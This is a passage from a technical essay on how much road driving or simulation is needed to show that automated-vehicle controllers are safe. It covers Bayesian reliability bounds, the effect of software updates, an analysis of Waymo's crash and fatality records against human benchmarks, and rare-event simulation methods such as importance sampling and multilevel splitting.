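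Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. An assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal ε. Infinitely many sets of prior probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic conclusion. For a failure-free test, the worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the rate the assessor wants to rule out. A bad system is then as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. Working out how much failure-free driving brings the probability of an acceptable rate to 95% gives

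n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to automated cars. They set p to the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and ε to a hundredth of that. The rule of three then requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%.

| Prior confidence that cars are 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
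|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with 95% confidence doesn't need the test, because they already believe the conclusion. The requirement also depends on ε, and would double to 137 million miles if the 90% confidence were only that the cars are twice as safe as people. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

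A single death can greatly lengthen a test that relies on a strong prior. For a stricter claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles if one fatal crash occurs, compared with 186 million if none does. The increase is so steep because the death changes the worst case. If good cars might be almost perfect, a death is nearly impossible for them, so the one that happened is strong evidence that the cars are bad. With a uniform prior, which gives every rate equal weight, one death raises the requirement much less, from 727 million miles to 1.15 billion.

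Where could 90% confidence come from? For conventional software, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that careful development can justify a high probability that the program contains no dangerous faults at all. If that probability is q, and a faulty program fails on each flight with probability f, the chance of surviving n flights is

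q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. At q = 99%, the chance that no such failure ever happens is at least 99%, even over the hundreds of millions of flights that one type of aircraft may make.

This claim is much harder to make for a neural network, for the same reasons that keep learned models out of aviation's most critical software. Zhao and colleagues hope to rely on simple safety monitors, written without machine learning, that could stop the car if the learned part goes wrong. Engineers can verify such a monitor by ordinary methods, but Bishop and colleagues object that its effectiveness depends on the vehicle it protects, so it still has to be tested as part of that vehicle.

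### Growing a fleet in stages

Regulators can approve a system for part of its lifetime at a time. Rushby and colleagues note that an aircraft may make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, far too few to support a claim about the life of the fleet. But those flights may be enough for the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. Six failure-free months then support a larger fleet for the next six, and so on. Bishop and colleagues develop this "bootstrapping" for automated vehicles by calculating a "confidence horizon", which is how much further a fleet can drive before its chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit. A fleet that grows faster reaches the horizon sooner.

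How well this works depends on the prior evidence. Suppose a fleet has one million clean hours and no other evidence of safety, and grows in stages that each have a 95% chance of passing without a catastrophe. By the formula t/(t + s), each stage can add only about 5% to the total hours driven so far, so reaching ten million hours takes 45 stages. The chance that all 45 pass is 1/10, the same as if the fleet had driven the extra nine million hours in one go. Staging limits the harm, since the operator can stop after the first catastrophe, but it doesn't make the cars safer. Other road users also bear the risk of the early stages, when the evidence is weakest.

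### Conditions the test has to meet

All of these formulas assume that the trials are a fair sample of future use. In an example from Ladkin, a particular combination of inputs puts critical software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. If that combination never appears in the old records but occasionally occurs in a new customer's plant, the software will keep failing there despite its failure-free record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

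Unrepresentative tests weakened the reliability claim for the software at Sizewell B. The original requirement was one failure in 10,000 demands. The licensing tests were intensive but did not reflect the demands the reactor would actually make, so the experts agreed to claim only one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough for the plant as a whole. According to Littlewood, the software later went through a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed for the original figure.

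The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 30,000 episodes by repeating 300 routes 100 times each, and the controller behaves the same way on every repeat, the test contains only 300 independent trials and supports a failure rate below 1%, not below 10⁻⁴. Long-running software that remembers past events has a similar problem. Ladkin considers an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours and argues that its hours are not interchangeable, because a crash may build up over a whole session. The natural trial is one complete run from start-up to shutdown, and there are far fewer runs than hours. For a car that remembers recent traffic, whole journeys are a safer unit than seconds.

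Assessors can include doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for failure-free tests that account for these doubts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds a second unknown, the chance that one failure will directly follow another, and uses the assessor's stated confidence that failures cluster.

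The 3/n bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, a clean record of n trials supports a bound of 6/n instead. For a driving system, even deciding what counts as a failure can be hard. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, and the only way to find out is to reconstruct what would have happened without it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a made-up log of 50,000 such decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. The exact bound on the rate of missed dangers is 1.3 in 10,000. If the log recorded only "four failures", all four might have been missed dangers, and the bound would rise to 1.8 in 10,000. The paper shows that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions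 even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

### What an update does to the evidence

The last condition is that the system stays the same, and developers of learned controllers routinely break it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix and counting only failure-free operation since then, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do. The case for this is at least as strong for a learned controller, because retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair, whereas a programmer who repairs hand-written code can identify the lines that changed.

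Under this rule, a company that updates its software often can never demonstrate a very low rate. If a fleet drives 10 million hours a year and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives about 1.2 million hours. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the company can claim a rate of at most about 2.6 per million hours. Even after 20 years without a catastrophe, it could not claim a lower rate for the version then on the road.

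*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that reusing the old version's reliability as a starting estimate for the new one is optimistic, even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the old version was equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 1,000. The new version then passes 1,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who started from the old version's probabilities would almost rule out a flaw and expect about 4 failures in 10 million demands. The correct figure is about 3 in 10,000, or 600 times higher, because a flaw that causes one failure in 1,000 demands could easily have stayed hidden.

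Zhao and colleagues instead ask the assessor for a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles that their earlier example required. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further testing. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if φ is 80%, about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed because the assessor's 90% confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version.

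More driving by the old version helps little. With φ at 80%, the formula always requires at least about 160 million miles from the new version, and this rises to about 260 million if the old version has driven ten billion. In the worst case, the remaining 20% of doubt covers the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the update spoiled it. The longer the old version drives without a death, the more likely it is that it was almost perfect, so this possibility becomes more likely too.

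The same mathematics applies when the software stays fixed and the conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the usual practice of keeping all the old evidence or none. In its example, a car with no failures in winter starts driving in summer, when dangerous conditions are rarer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones. If the car has already completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, the winter evidence raises confidence from 84% to 90% that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

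Weather records and traffic counts can support the claim that summer is easier, but there is no comparable data to show that a retrained network is no worse in every situation that matters. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. A developer could run both versions through the same tests, but a difference of one catastrophe in ten million hours would be as hard to detect as in the original demonstration.

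## What do the driving records of robotaxis demonstrate so far?

By the end of 2015, Google's self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many miles such cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Showing that they match the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles takes the 275 million death-free miles given earlier, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

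Other questions need far more driving. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that robotaxis beat a human death rate H by some fraction A, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success, takes about

6.2 × (1 − A)/A² ÷ H miles

The formula gives 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement and 215 billion for a 5% improvement. Small improvements take so many more miles to demonstrate because A is squared. The formula breaks down for very large improvements because it assumes a fair number of deaths, but the exact method from the previous section still works. A car five times as safe as human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing a test of 578 million miles that allows two deaths.

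Kalra and Paddock correctly concluded that no company could gather this evidence before releasing its cars to the public, but fleets have grown far beyond the 100 cars in their example. Waymo's driverless mileage rose from about 330,000 in 2021 to 40 million in 2024. The total reached 220 million by March 2026 and 271.3 million by June. At that pace, Waymo would have passed 275 million about a week later.

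### Three serious crashes instead of 58

Waymo's safety page reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%, but doesn't give the number of crashes Waymo had. The two figures imply that Waymo had three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The city percentages imply that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

Waymo's three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 0.029 crashes per million miles (7.75 ÷ 271.3). The human benchmark is 0.21, so if that benchmark is right, Waymo's true rate is at least 86% lower, with 95% confidence. The bound would reach the human rate only if the count had missed more than 40 serious crashes.

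Waymo's count probably misses a few serious crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report confirming the injury, and marks the others "unknown". The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a June 2026 report of a crash in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The only serious crash counted for Phoenix is probably an earlier fatal one, so the Scottsdale crash may not have been counted yet.

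The site also lists crashes since June with serious or life-threatening injuries, in Los Angeles in July and September, in Atlanta in October and in Phoenix in November. If all five cases count and Waymo had driven about 355 million miles by the end of November, it would have had eight serious crashes, compared with about 75 for human drivers over the same distance. Its rate would still be at least 80% lower than theirs.

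### The fatal crashes

At least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. On 19 January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a Waymo stopped at a red light, and one person died in the six-car pile-up, according to SegmentFault. Humanoid Liability calls this the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside.

The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn right (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report*). Another car then ran over the motorcyclist and drove away (Boing Boing, 2025). The third was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

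Taken literally, the zero-failure test no longer applied after the first death. With two deaths by June 2026, Waymo would need 578 million miles to support the claim that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Even that requirement is lenient, because nobody fixed the number of allowed deaths in advance.

The benchmark of 1.09 is also a poor match because it divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on every kind of road. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides a closer one. In the areas where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with the two Waymo had.

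A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so Waymo narrowly misses the 95% standard. Waymo probably has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the evidence is much weaker than for serious injuries. The human rate also isn't adjusted for the streets Waymo uses. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a test of deaths alone and doesn't publish one.

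The Waymo doesn't appear to have started any of the three crashes, but excluding these deaths would be fair only if the benchmark also excluded fatal crashes that human drivers didn't cause. If human drivers caused half of the fatal crashes they were in, the benchmark would fall to 1.1 per 100 million miles, and a clean record would have to cover about 272 million miles. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June, but the one-half figure is a guess, and Waymo doesn't publish findings of fault.

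### An outside check

Kusano and colleagues, who work with Waymo's data, used the company's method to compare crash types over 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Waymo now applies the same method to nearly five times that distance on its safety page. The improvement over human drivers varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo has had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections instead of the 404 that human drivers would have had, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes instead of 169.

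Teoh and colleagues instead started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies, and removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents. They then dropped those that were not on public roads, were not real crashes or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met this standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymos.

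| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate overall (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) but slightly higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which are compatible with any true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so it is almost uninformative. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes was 84% below the city's benchmark.

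Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.49. Teoh and colleagues don't adjust for unreported crashes or for the streets Waymo uses, and their San Francisco area includes Oakland. But they also count fewer injury crashes for Waymo, partly because they usually leave out people who complained of pain and then left the scene, so the overall reductions are similar, at 82% and 81%. In San Francisco alone, the reductions are 90% and 76%, so the size of the improvement in any one city depends quite heavily on the benchmark.

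### Do the objections hold?

The IIHS study largely addresses the complaint that Waymo evaluates its own safety, but it still relies on Waymo's mileage figures and crash descriptions. Waymo would have to have driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million for the 68% reduction to disappear, and about 14 million instead of 271 million for the reduction in serious injuries to disappear.

Differences in crash reporting mostly bias comparisons with human drivers against Waymo. Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact, while about half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues found a record of police involvement in only 68% of the Waymo crashes they had confidently rated as reportable, which suggests that they included some crashes human drivers would not have reported.

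Injury figures are lower partly because some robotaxis are empty when they crash. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study, and 81% of those crashes injured no one, compared with 55% when the car had passengers. Avoiding injuries this way may benefit the city, but it makes the figures less useful for judging a passenger's risk. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%, so empty cars can't explain most of the improvement.

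Waymo has driven too few miles on motorways for a comparison, so none of these results applies there. Waymo's comparison also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes exclude such vehicles too. A robotaxi can therefore contribute to harm without entering the statistics. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain.

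These crashes seem to be rare. Understanding AI examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment from August 2025 to March 2026, and only two involved no contact with the Waymo. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human drivers, although the uncertainty range just barely includes no difference. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Waymos brake in ways people don't expect. Waymo wrote the descriptions of the 78 crashes, so they are better evidence of what hit what than of who was to blame.

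Pooling software versions matters much more for deaths than for injuries. Waymo combines all its driverless miles and argues that recent miles make up most of the total. Its earlier figure of 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles implies three crashes, as does its later figure, so Waymo counted no new ones over the next 100 million miles. Even with the Scottsdale crash added, the rate for those 100 million miles would be at least 77% below the benchmark. A single version could show on its own that it beats the human rate of serious crashes, because that takes only 14 million miles without one, or about four weeks of driving at Waymo's present pace. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about eight months, and the software may well change in that time.

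A robotaxi fleet can also have a good crash record despite a known defect. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* says that in November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether a Waymo software fix had stopped its cars from driving past school buses with their stop signs out. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date by which Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

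Remote help limits what the driving record shows about learned control. In confusing situations, a Waymo car can request information from remote staff, so the crash rate measures the safety of the whole service, including those staff. That is the rate relevant to passengers, but it doesn't show how safe the controller would be without help, or if each helper were responsible for five times as many cars.

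### Tesla and other operators

Understanding AI counted two injury crashes in Tesla's federal crash reports for July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. Tesla redacts nearly everything else in the reports, including the descriptions of what happened. Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage. Two injury crashes would be three times the human benchmark for Austin, where Tesla runs its service, if Tesla's cars had driven 200,000 miles, but less than a third of it if they had driven two million. The federal reports therefore can't show whether Tesla's service is very safe.

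The same problem applies to Zoox, which had five injury crashes from August to mid-March, and May Mobility, which had two. Some of their cars had safety drivers, and one of May Mobility's crashes happened after the safety driver fell asleep.

Apollo Go, a Chinese operator, had driven 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but China publishes no crash data. In April its cars stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some of them on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault that hits every car at once breaks the assumption that a fleet's miles are independent trials, so even millions of uneventful miles are weak evidence against that kind of failure.

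### How far a fleet must drive for each target

The next table gives the mileage needed to support each road target at 95% confidence. The last column assumes no failures and 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's current pace.

| Target | Miles with no failures | Miles with two failures | Time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate of injury crashes (3.77 per million miles) | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 1.5 days |
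| Human rate of airbag crashes (1.61 per million miles) | 1.9 million | 3.9 million | 3.4 days |
| Human rate of serious-injury crashes (0.21 per million miles) | 14 million | 30 million | 4 weeks |
| Human rate of fatal crashes, Waymo's areas (2.2 per 100 million miles) | 136 million | 286 million | 8 months |
| US death rate (1.09 per 100 million miles) | 275 million | 578 million | 16 months |
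| 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, at 30 mph | 0.9 billion | 1.9 billion | 4.5 years |
| 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, at 30 mph | 90 billion | 189 billion | 450 years |

At an average of 30 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about nine million hours. Two deaths in that time is a rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly twice the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷. But a fleet that exactly met the criterion would have two or more deaths in nine million hours 23% of the time, so the record doesn't show that Waymo fails to meet it. Waymo could show whether it meets the criterion within a few years if its fleet grows as planned and regulators accept evidence from several software versions.

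To support the 10⁻⁹ target that Mobileye has proposed, a fleet five times the size of Waymo's would have to drive 90 billion miles without a death, which would take 90 years. This assumes an average speed of 30 mph. At 20 mph, which is probably closer to real city driving, the requirement falls to 60 billion miles, but the number of hours is the same, so it would still take 90 years if the cars ran for as many hours a year.

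## Can simulation find rare failures faster than the road does?

A simulator can run thousands of virtual cars at once, and nobody gets hurt when one of them crashes. Plain random simulation is still slow at measuring rare failures. If a controller fails with probability p per run, N runs produce about Np failures, give or take √(Np), so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 1/√(Np). Getting that down to 10% takes about 100 failures, which means

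N ≈ 100/p

That is 33 times as many runs as a failure-free demonstration needs, because measuring a rate takes more evidence than showing that it is below a limit. Measuring a rate of one failure in a billion hours this way takes 100 billion simulated hours. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, 10,000 processors would need 38 years.

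### Importance sampling

Most random runs are uneventful and reveal little about crashes. Importance sampling means simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If r(x) is the probability of situation x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

estimated rate = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) r(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where c is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that doesn't. The estimate is right on average as long as the test gives some chance to every situation in which the car can fail. (The same kind of weighting lets engineers judge a new policy from an old policy's logged data.)

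Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one scene out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those scenes and never crashes otherwise. Its failure rate is one in a million, so plain simulation needs 100 million runs. A tester can instead put a pedestrian in half of the scenes, which gives each of those scenes a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 have a pedestrian and about 100 end in a crash, so the estimate is

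100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

The relative error is again 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Now suppose the car also crashes in one of every 500,000 ordinary scenes, perhaps because it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. The true rate is then three in a million. The 10,000 ordinary runs have only a 2% chance of including a shadow crash, so the tester will nearly always report about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. In the rare test that does include one, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to about 100 in a million. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but very few of them are close to it.

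*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this kind of error can go undetected. In a simple case, one input follows a standard bell curve, and failures occur above 4 and below −3. A tester who knows only about the upper region and draws samples from a bell curve centred on 4 will almost certainly estimate a failure rate 44 times too low, and the usual error calculation will not reveal the problem. Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead, using a classifier that errs only by labelling safe situations as dangerous. This works if pushing an input further in a dangerous direction never makes the situation safe again.

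Testers of a real driving system don't know in advance where its failures are, so they have to learn q. O'Kelly and colleagues used the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, shifts the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous ones and repeats. They recreated a stretch of Interstate 80 in California, where a learned controller shared the road with five vehicles whose behaviour came from recordings of human traffic. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. The learned distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

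That comparison leaves out the runs needed to learn the distribution. For an event with a probability of around 10⁻⁵, 100,000 importance-sampling runs gave a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 14.1 × 10⁻⁶ for the same number of plain runs. But learning the distribution had taken another 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If all 600,000 had been plain runs, the standard error would have been about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. The method saves runs only if failures are rarer than this or testers can reuse the learned distribution.

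The results for a second, camera-based controller are also slightly worrying. All four importance-sampling estimates were 33% to 56% lower than those from plain simulation. Chance could explain much of this, since the four estimates share the same runs, but importance sampling would also give low estimates if it missed a group of failures.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. The tester picks a danger score, such as time to collision, and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, each more dangerous than the last. The failure probability is then a product:

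P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(failure given the last level)

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 10⁻⁶, and 0.1 is easy to measure. The tester runs a batch of random scenarios and keeps the most dangerous 10%, which set the first danger level. The tester then replaces the rest with copies of these and makes small random changes to each copy, keeping it above the current level without distorting how common different scenarios are. The most dangerous 10% of the new batch set the next level.

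If the stages were independent, each stage of N runs would add 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, to the squared relative error. Six stages would add 54/N, so a relative error of 10% would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, about 3,000 times fewer than the 100 million plain runs.

In practice, the copies are not independent, because they descend from the same few scenarios. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, which applies splitting to networks, notes that the product of the stage estimates is unbiased under ideal independent sampling. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on where the tester puts the levels. Splitting can also miss failures in the same way as importance sampling. If every surviving scenario involves a pedestrian, small changes to those scenarios may never produce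 a shadow crash.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had driven more than 10 million miles. In each run, OpenPilot drove among five other vehicles on a simulated motorway for up to ten seconds, and it failed if it came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. About one run in 10,000 failed, or one failure per 1,250 miles. Splitting alone reduced the variance of the estimate by up to ten times compared with the same number of plain runs. Adding an importance sampler trained on the failures it found raised this to about 100 times, even after counting the runs spent on splitting. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain simulation did better.

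In some of the failures, direct sunlight blinded the camera. OpenPilot's vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software made poor use of that warning and accelerated into the car. Neither part had failed badly by itself, so testing them separately would have missed the problem.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the hard levels with a penalty on safe scenarios that grows at each stage. It also uses the slope of the danger score to move scenarios towards failure, which requires a simulator that can calculate that slope.

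### Learning where a controller fails

Splitting needs a score that measures how close a run is to failure, but some simulations give only a pass or fail result, and a good controller passes nearly every time. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this by using failures from earlier in training, when the controller was worse. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training, then used its predictions to choose difficult starts for the finished controller.

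They tested the idea on a simulated racing car and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. A typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 random episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Random testing would therefore have needed more episodes than training to have a 95% chance of finding a fall. With the predictor, it took 33 episodes to find one. The predictor typically reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for the car.

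Estimating the failure rate was much harder than finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover every weak spot, while an adversary needs only one to cause a crash. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, a 34-fold reduction. The reduction for the car was 14-fold. To avoid ruling out any start, Uesato and colleagues chose starts with odds based on the square root of the predicted failure probability, which is the best choice if the predictions are exact.

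The approach assumes that the finished controller fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. Vardhan and Sztipanovits tried it on a learned braking system in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022). Finding a failure took an average of 30,298 episodes when they were chosen at random, 24 with the predictor, and 6 with a model that generated new scenarios resembling past failures. They also found that the predictor's quality varied a lot, because controllers don't improve steadily during training and old failures can stop being relevant.

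In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to make the surrounding traffic dangerous. Most simulated vehicles drove as people do, while the network set the probability that the most threatening one would make a hostile move. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled in this setting because nearly every moment of driving is irrelevant to a crash. In a related task, Feng and colleagues removed 99.3% of time steps from the training data, and the network could then learn from the rest.

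On a simulated two-lane motorway, the hostile traffic raised the crash rate of a driving model from 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.21 × 10⁻³ per 400-metre test. After weighting, the estimate matched the natural rate. Getting it to within 30% took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. When the network instead learned from data it had collected with its own current policy, it caused more crashes as training went on but underestimated the true rate, so producing many crashes does not guarantee that a test measures their frequency accurately.

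The table compares the savings in measuring a rate. The last column gives the plain simulation runs that the researchers used to check the answer.

| Study | System | Failure rate per run | Saving | Plain runs as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Simulated racing car | About 10⁻³ | 14-fold | 5 million |
| Uesato and colleagues | Simulated humanoid | About 10⁻⁵ | 34-fold | 20 million |
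| O'Kelly and colleagues | Learned motorway driver | About 10⁻⁵ | 2- to 16-fold, before learning costs | 1.3 million |
| Norden and colleagues | OpenPilot | About 10⁻⁴ | About 100-fold | 160,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Simulated driving model | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,100-fold | 234 million |
| Feng and colleagues | Real car, virtual traffic | About 10⁻⁶ | Over 100,000-fold | None |

The last row covers a real car driving round two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual vehicles. The estimates settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Plain testing would have taken more than 20 million tests on each track, so nobody could run it to check whether the small samples had missed a type of crash.

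Some newer work looks for failures without estimating how often they would occur. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks by simulating a vehicle that cut in front while the truck's estimate of its position was distorted. Random distortions caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. A learned adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a generative model did so in 3.1%. The adversary's distortions were far less likely to occur naturally, and it tended to find one kind of failure, while the generative model found a wider range. Engineers can use both sets of crashes to improve the truck.

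### Proving part of the program safe

In September 2026, Ray and Thakkar, in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combined sampling with program analysis. Their tool, DiSE, divides a program's possible inputs into regions and asks an automated prover whether every input in a region gives a safe result. Regions with a proof need no testing, so DiSE samples only from the remainder. If the remainder has probability w, showing that the failure rate is below a target p* with 95% confidence takes about

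3w/p* failure-free runs

For a target of 10⁻⁹, plain testing takes 3 billion runs, but 3,000 are enough if the prover covers all but a millionth of the probability. DiSE also counts any region it has neither proved nor sampled as a possible failure, so it doesn't leave out failures in regions it overlooks.

The 3,000 figure was calculated rather than measured in an experiment. Ray and Thakkar tested DiSE on small programs that process whole numbers, with a limit of 2,000 samples. In one set of 126 programs, DiSE found the exact rate for 59, but plain sampling gave a tighter result for 62. DiSE needed up to 100 times fewer runs when failures were rare and confined to particular regions. A neural network that reads camera images is much harder to analyse, and Norden and colleagues point out that exact verification is computationally intractable for most modern networks.

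DiSE's error bounds remain valid even though its stopping point depends on its results. Many rare-event methods give only a single estimate or an error range that becomes accurate as the number of runs grows. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) partly addresses this problem with guarantees for a finite number of samples.

### Extrapolating from near misses

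Near misses are much more common than crashes, and a fleet can record them on real roads. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, offers a way to estimate one from the other. Suppose a near miss is any encounter with a safety margin of less than u seconds, and a crash is a margin of zero. Under fairly general conditions, margins far out in the tail follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution, which gives

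P(crash given a near miss) = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as the margin shrinks, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline speeds up or slows down. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ).

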